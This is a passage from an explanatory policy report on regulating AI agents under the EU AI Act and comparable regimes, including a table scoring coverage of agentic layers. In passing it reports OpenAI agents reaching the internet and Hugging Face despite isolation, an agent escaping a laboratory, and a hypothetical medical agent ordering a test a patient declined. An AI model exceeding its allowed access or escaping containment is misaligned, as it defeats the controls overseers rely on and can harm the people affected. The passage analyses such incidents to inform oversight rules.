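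A provider that cannot trace the drift cannot tell when the agent has crossed this line, or show that the agent remains accurate and under human oversight. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act".

Their conclusion applies only to some agents. It doesn't rule out a high-risk agent whose provider records its changes well enough to check them, or a customer service agent with no high-risk use. It also rests partly on draft standards from January 2026. Most of these were confidential, so the team used the Act itself to infer what the standards would have to require. The high-risk duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so providers have until then to solve the problem.

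### Are the existing definitions enough?

The Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "sufficient to cover AI agents". Nannini and colleagues agree, but object that a company can know the Act applies to its agent without knowing how to comply. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the Commission describes its thinking as preliminary.

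The Commission has given model developers some guidance on agents. An agent's autonomy and use of tools can affect whether the underlying model counts as a systemic risk, and under the Code of Practice, developers should consider how people might use their models in agents. Companies that build the agents have much less guidance.

In a harsher critique, *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that the Act depends too heavily on a system's "intended purpose", because an agent chooses its intermediate steps while it works and its developer cannot foresee them. They also think the division between providers and deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, breaks down. For example, a company that downloaded an open model and connected it to a live database would have created the most dangerous feature itself, even though somebody else built the model.

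Responsibility can be hard to divide, but it goes too far to treat every intermediate step as unforeseeable. OpenAI could have predicted that agents might try to reach the internet, because one had already done so in May, though it could not have predicted the exact route to Hugging Face. A regulator can reasonably require a developer to guard against a known type of behaviour without expecting it to predict each action.

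Rewriting the definition of an AI system would therefore solve little. The Commission could do more by issuing guidance on how to limit an agent's permissions, what records to keep and when drift requires a new assessment.

### Scoring how far the rules reach

A wider comparison also shows the gap between covering an agent and controlling what it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an AI system's operation into eight layers. It classes four as classical (source data, information retrieval, the model and its output) and four as agentic (memory, the agent's planning and authority, its actions, and the feedback that follows).

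They gave each of six regimes a score for each layer:

- 0 means that no provision reaches the layer.
- 1 means that a provision reaches it only indirectly, or through voluntary guidance.
- 2 means that a general duty reaches it.
- 3 means that a specific, enforceable duty targets it.

The averages below come from their published scores.

| Regime | Classical layers | Agentic layers | Agent's planning and authority |
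|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| China's AI rules | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| US federal and state law | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| India's data protection law | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

Across all six, the average falls from 1.9 on the classical layers to 1.0 on the agentic ones. The EU's broad statute and China's separate rules have the same average on the agentic layers, so neither strategy has a clear advantage there. Darapaneni and colleagues expect China to add a binding rule on agents because it has regulated each new AI technology in turn. They think the EU is more likely to issue a guideline or revise the Act.

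One example of what the scores mean is a medical agent that can order tests. Its notes record that a patient has declined further testing, but it books a test anyway. The software might comply with every rule on medical devices and data, while no AI rule determined whether the agent had the authority to order the test.

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the scores represent three people's interpretation of the laws, and they explain each score so that readers can change it. Some scores are hard to reconcile with their scale. The NIST framework is voluntary, which should limit it to 1, but it gets 3 for its coverage of models and outputs. Without the two voluntary instruments, the four legal regimes average 1.8 and 0.8, so the gap remains.

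The AI Act's score of zero for agents is also debatable. It is fair if the score measures rules on what authority a person can give an agent. But the Commission points out that the Act's general duties cover agents, which could justify a 2. The EU's agentic average would then rise from 1.0 to 1.5, still well below its 2.25 on the classical layers.

Their account of China stops at the 2025 labelling rule and omits the May 2026 Opinions and the July rules on humanlike services. Adding the Opinions might raise China's agent score from 0 to 1, because the scale counts voluntary guidance, but it would not create a duty to report an agent's escape from a laboratory.

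Singapore published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026, about 15 months after Anthropic released computer use and more than three months before China's Opinions. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before deploying it, keep people accountable for it and use technical controls. The framework carries no penalty and does not require anyone to report an incident.

This advice covers the practical details that Osmond and Jego consider most important, such as an agent's permissions and its isolation from other systems. But OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though OpenAI had isolated them. A binding version of the Singapore framework would need to require companies to put such barriers in place and also have somebody test whether they work.
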